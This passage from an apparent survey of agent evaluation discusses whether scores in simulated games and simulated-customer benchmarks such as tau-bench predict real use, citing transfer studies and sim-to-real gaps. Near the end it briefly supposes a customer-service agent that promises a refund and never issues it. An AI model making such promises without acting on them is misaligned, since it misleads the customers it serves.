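These tests use simulated worlds because exact scoring requires a known true state. With that state, a program can establish which fact an agent had wrong, when the error began, and whether the agent could have known better. Ordinary conversations with customers have no such record. One objection to all these tests is that success in a toy world predicts little about agents in real use, because the worlds are small, their rules are often arbitrary, and a model may fail for reasons that would never come up at work.

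The two arguments are compatible, because a test can measure a narrow ability very precisely even if that ability doesn't matter elsewhere. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

A model's score on one task doesn't always predict its score on another, even within the same game. In real time, Gemini defused more single-module bombs than any other model, but Sonnet and GPT-5.2 solved more modules in the full missions. Tests of separate skills predicted performance somewhat better. The models' ranking on questions about screenshots matched their ranking as Defusers, except that Gemini fell from first to third. This is weak evidence of a connection because it covers only five models.

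Scores on some simulated tests agree with each other. Barres and colleagues cite IntellAgent, which generates customer-service tests automatically and whose developers report that its scores correlate strongly with those on τ-bench. However, agreement with another simulation is easier than agreement with people. In Decrypto, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest language model when models played each other, but it did worse than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B when people gave the hints.

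Training a model on one game can also raise its scores on other tasks. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 examples from o3's Hanabi games, which raised its average Hanabi score with the program's deductions from about 5 to about 12. They then tested it on a game in which ten agents choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target and learn only whether their total is too high or too low. The trained model won 73.0% and 71.5% of games in two sets of 200, compared with 61.0% and 60.5% before training. Its accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%.

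Something in the training helped outside Hanabi, but the model was not compared with one trained for as long on other material, and the number game is also a toy world. Transfer can also fail, as when a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on stories about people's beliefs did no better at Decrypto than the original.

The closest evidence about real use comes from replacing the simulated customer with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. They ran each task with three separate groups of people and compared the results with those from 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers, which were more cooperative than people and showed less frustration.

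The size of the gap depends on the simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate across them. The gap was 9.6 percentage points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 with GPT-5.1. The groups of people also differed from one another by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o predicted the agent's success nearly as well as another group of people would have, although it communicated very differently from them.

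An average can also hide differences between groups of customers. In the smaller study by Seshadri and colleagues, the gap between simulated and real customers was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants rated each conversation on whether the agent had done the task, how efficient it was, and whether they would use it again. The database score was largely unrelated to the quality they perceived. Only one final state counts as correct, although a customer might be happy with another, and correctly refusing a request earns the same credit as completing one. Later audits found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench, which may explain some of the mismatch.

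Neither study follows agents that a company has deployed, and the participants acted out written instructions with no money at stake. Customer ratings couldn't simply replace the database check, because customers can't see the records and may give a high rating to an agent that promised a refund and never issued it.
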